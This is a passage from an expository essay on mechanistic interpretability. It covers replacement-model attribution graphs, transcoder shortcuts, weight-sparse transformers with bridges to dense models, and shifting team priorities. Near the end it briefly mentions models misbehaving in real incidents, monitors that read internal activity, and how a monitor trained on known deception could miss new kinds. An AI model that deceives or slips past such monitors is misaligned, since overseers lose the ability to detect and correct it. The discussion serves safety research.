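The local model's output matches the original model's by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues test its pathways by perturbing the original. They choose a group of features, usually reverse the sign of the group's activity, and add the resulting change to the original's MLP outputs. If the graph is right, downstream features should change as predicted.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how specific a prediction can be. It has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left most of the other path intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas using the 6 twice would give 92. The experiment supports the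 division into two paths more strongly than it supports any detailed account of how the last-digit path works.

More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same perturbation in the original and in the local replacement model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from direction, because even with ideal scaling, a change with a cosine similarity of 0.8 misses 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the true change.

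The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its predicted size could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model would rescale a large change and the substitute doesn't.

Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often than smaller ones did, but their perturbation effects were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in magnitude. Someone choosing a substitute by its outputs would therefore have picked the one that responded less like the original.

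These tests are also more lenient than they look. The attention patterns stayed fixed during the perturbations, so the tests didn't measure any effect that would have passed through a change in attention. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed several features at once, tried a range of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They describe this validation as coarse and say that the graphs' predictions are much more detailed than such experiments can check.

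### How sparsity rewards shortcuts

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to it.

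The training penalty can favour the shorter version. Suppose the original's first MLP block detects "Copenhagen" and writes a vector u to the residual stream, and the second block reads u and writes a vector v, which means "Denmark". Both vectors have length 1. A transcoder could copy this arrangement with two features, one for each block, or it could use a single first-layer feature that writes u to the first block's output and v to the second's. Both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly. With c = 1 and all activities equal to 1, the penalty is 2·tanh(1) = 1.52 for two features and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for one, so training pushes the transcoder toward the single feature.

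Removing u after the first block is an intervention that distinguishes the original from the single-feature version. The original also loses v, because its second block computes v from u, while v remains in the single-feature version. The usual training objective includes no such interventions, so it doesn't reward the transcoder for keeping the two steps separate. Separate transcoders for each layer can't merge the steps this way, because a feature in one layer can't write directly to the MLP output of another, but they explain less of the computation.

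A readable graph does not establish that the original model works as the graph depicts. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect evidence that feature-based methods, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a replacement model, one alternative would be a transcoder of the same size trained on a copy of the language model with random weights. If its graphs looked equally sensible and passed as many perturbation tests, the original results would reflect the method more than what the model had learned.

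### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplified the model's connections instead of adding a layer of features. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

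They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning program learned which neurons and channels to keep and which to fix at their average activity, trading off accuracy against circuit size. At the same accuracy, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about as well. A model could still do a task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, but removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

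In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the matching mark. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

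A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's activity over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

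Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the complete sparse model. They also made the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are good tests of the explanation because they use inputs unlike those from which the researchers derived it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they rely on an average too. This is weaker evidence that they share the rest of the circuit, because any mechanism that dilutes a signal over a long text would fail in the same way.

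### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

A sparse model trained from scratch is a separate model of the same data, so its neat circuits could be a product of its form. To explain a particular dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it and connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder f, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which translates back. Besides learning to predict the next token, the sparse model and the bridges have three targets:

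- Each encoder should predict the sparse model's activity from the dense model's, and each decoder should do the reverse.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model continues from the translated activity, the output should match that of the dense model alone.
- The same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense model continues.

The first target is close to the condition for conjugacy, with layers in place of time steps. Write M_d for a block of the dense model and M_s for the corresponding block of the sparse one. If the encoders made no errors on the training text, then for every state h that the dense model reaches on that text,

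f_next(M_d(h)) = M_s(f(h))

where f_next is the encoder at the following bridge. The other two targets resemble interchange interventions, except that the inserted activity comes from the other model rather than from another input. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues include only those with a single switch between models.

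They tested the result by steering. In a bridged pair of four-layer models, they found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, calculated how the channel would differ for a single mark, translated that difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they steered with a channel that distinguished lines starting with words like "while" from lines starting with "return". This had the expected effect on whether the dense model produced a colon, but a weaker one.

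Both results show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that influences the relevant choice. They don't show that the dense model determines the quotation mark's type the same way the sparse circuit does, or that it has no other way to determine it. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary. A stronger test would perturb each part of the sparse circuit in turn and compare the size of the effects in the two models, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for their replacement models.

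Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, which limits how far the method can go. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look in it for patterns that also occur in larger models. They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

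### Reading the original instead

All of these methods assume that the original model is too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes that assumption. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the image-model circuit that first served as an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron turned out to read that combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata now regards the example as an error.

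In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons' responses have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs had a connection that earlier tools missed. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak a response must be for the researcher to ignore it.

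If this is right, researchers have less need for a second model whose fidelity they must then establish. They would still have to test their descriptions of the neurons, which also simplify the original. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, summarises a related Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain models raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. The pruned network is itself a simplified model, and it could still make large errors on rare prompts despite the small average increase. The reply stresses that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, which makes the choice of test prompts important. Friedman and colleagues raised the same concern about compressed models.

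### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The replacement models had been part of that effort. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studies of how models think at other levels of abstraction.

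Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, but much of the argument is about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what a model was computing when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes that move as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress empirically.

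These decisions are evidence about the resources complete substitutes require and how soon they might be useful, but only indirect evidence about whether they are possible. The technical evidence is more specific. With 10 million features for an 18-layer model, the replacement model still gave a different output from the original on half the test prompts, its graphs left attention unexplained, and it lost accuracy as a perturbation passed through the layers. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a complete substitute would be about as hard to understand as the original.

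Partial substitutes can still suggest mechanisms for researchers to test in the original model, which is mainly how Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use its newer methods for translating a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey says these methods aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor only has to detect a particular problem, not account for the whole computation, and researchers can test it on cases where they know what the model was doing.

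The choice of test cases also matters more when the target is narrower. A substitute trained only on known examples of deception could be faithful on all of them and still miss a new kind. Similarly, the compressed models of bracket languages diverged from their originals on unfamiliar strings.
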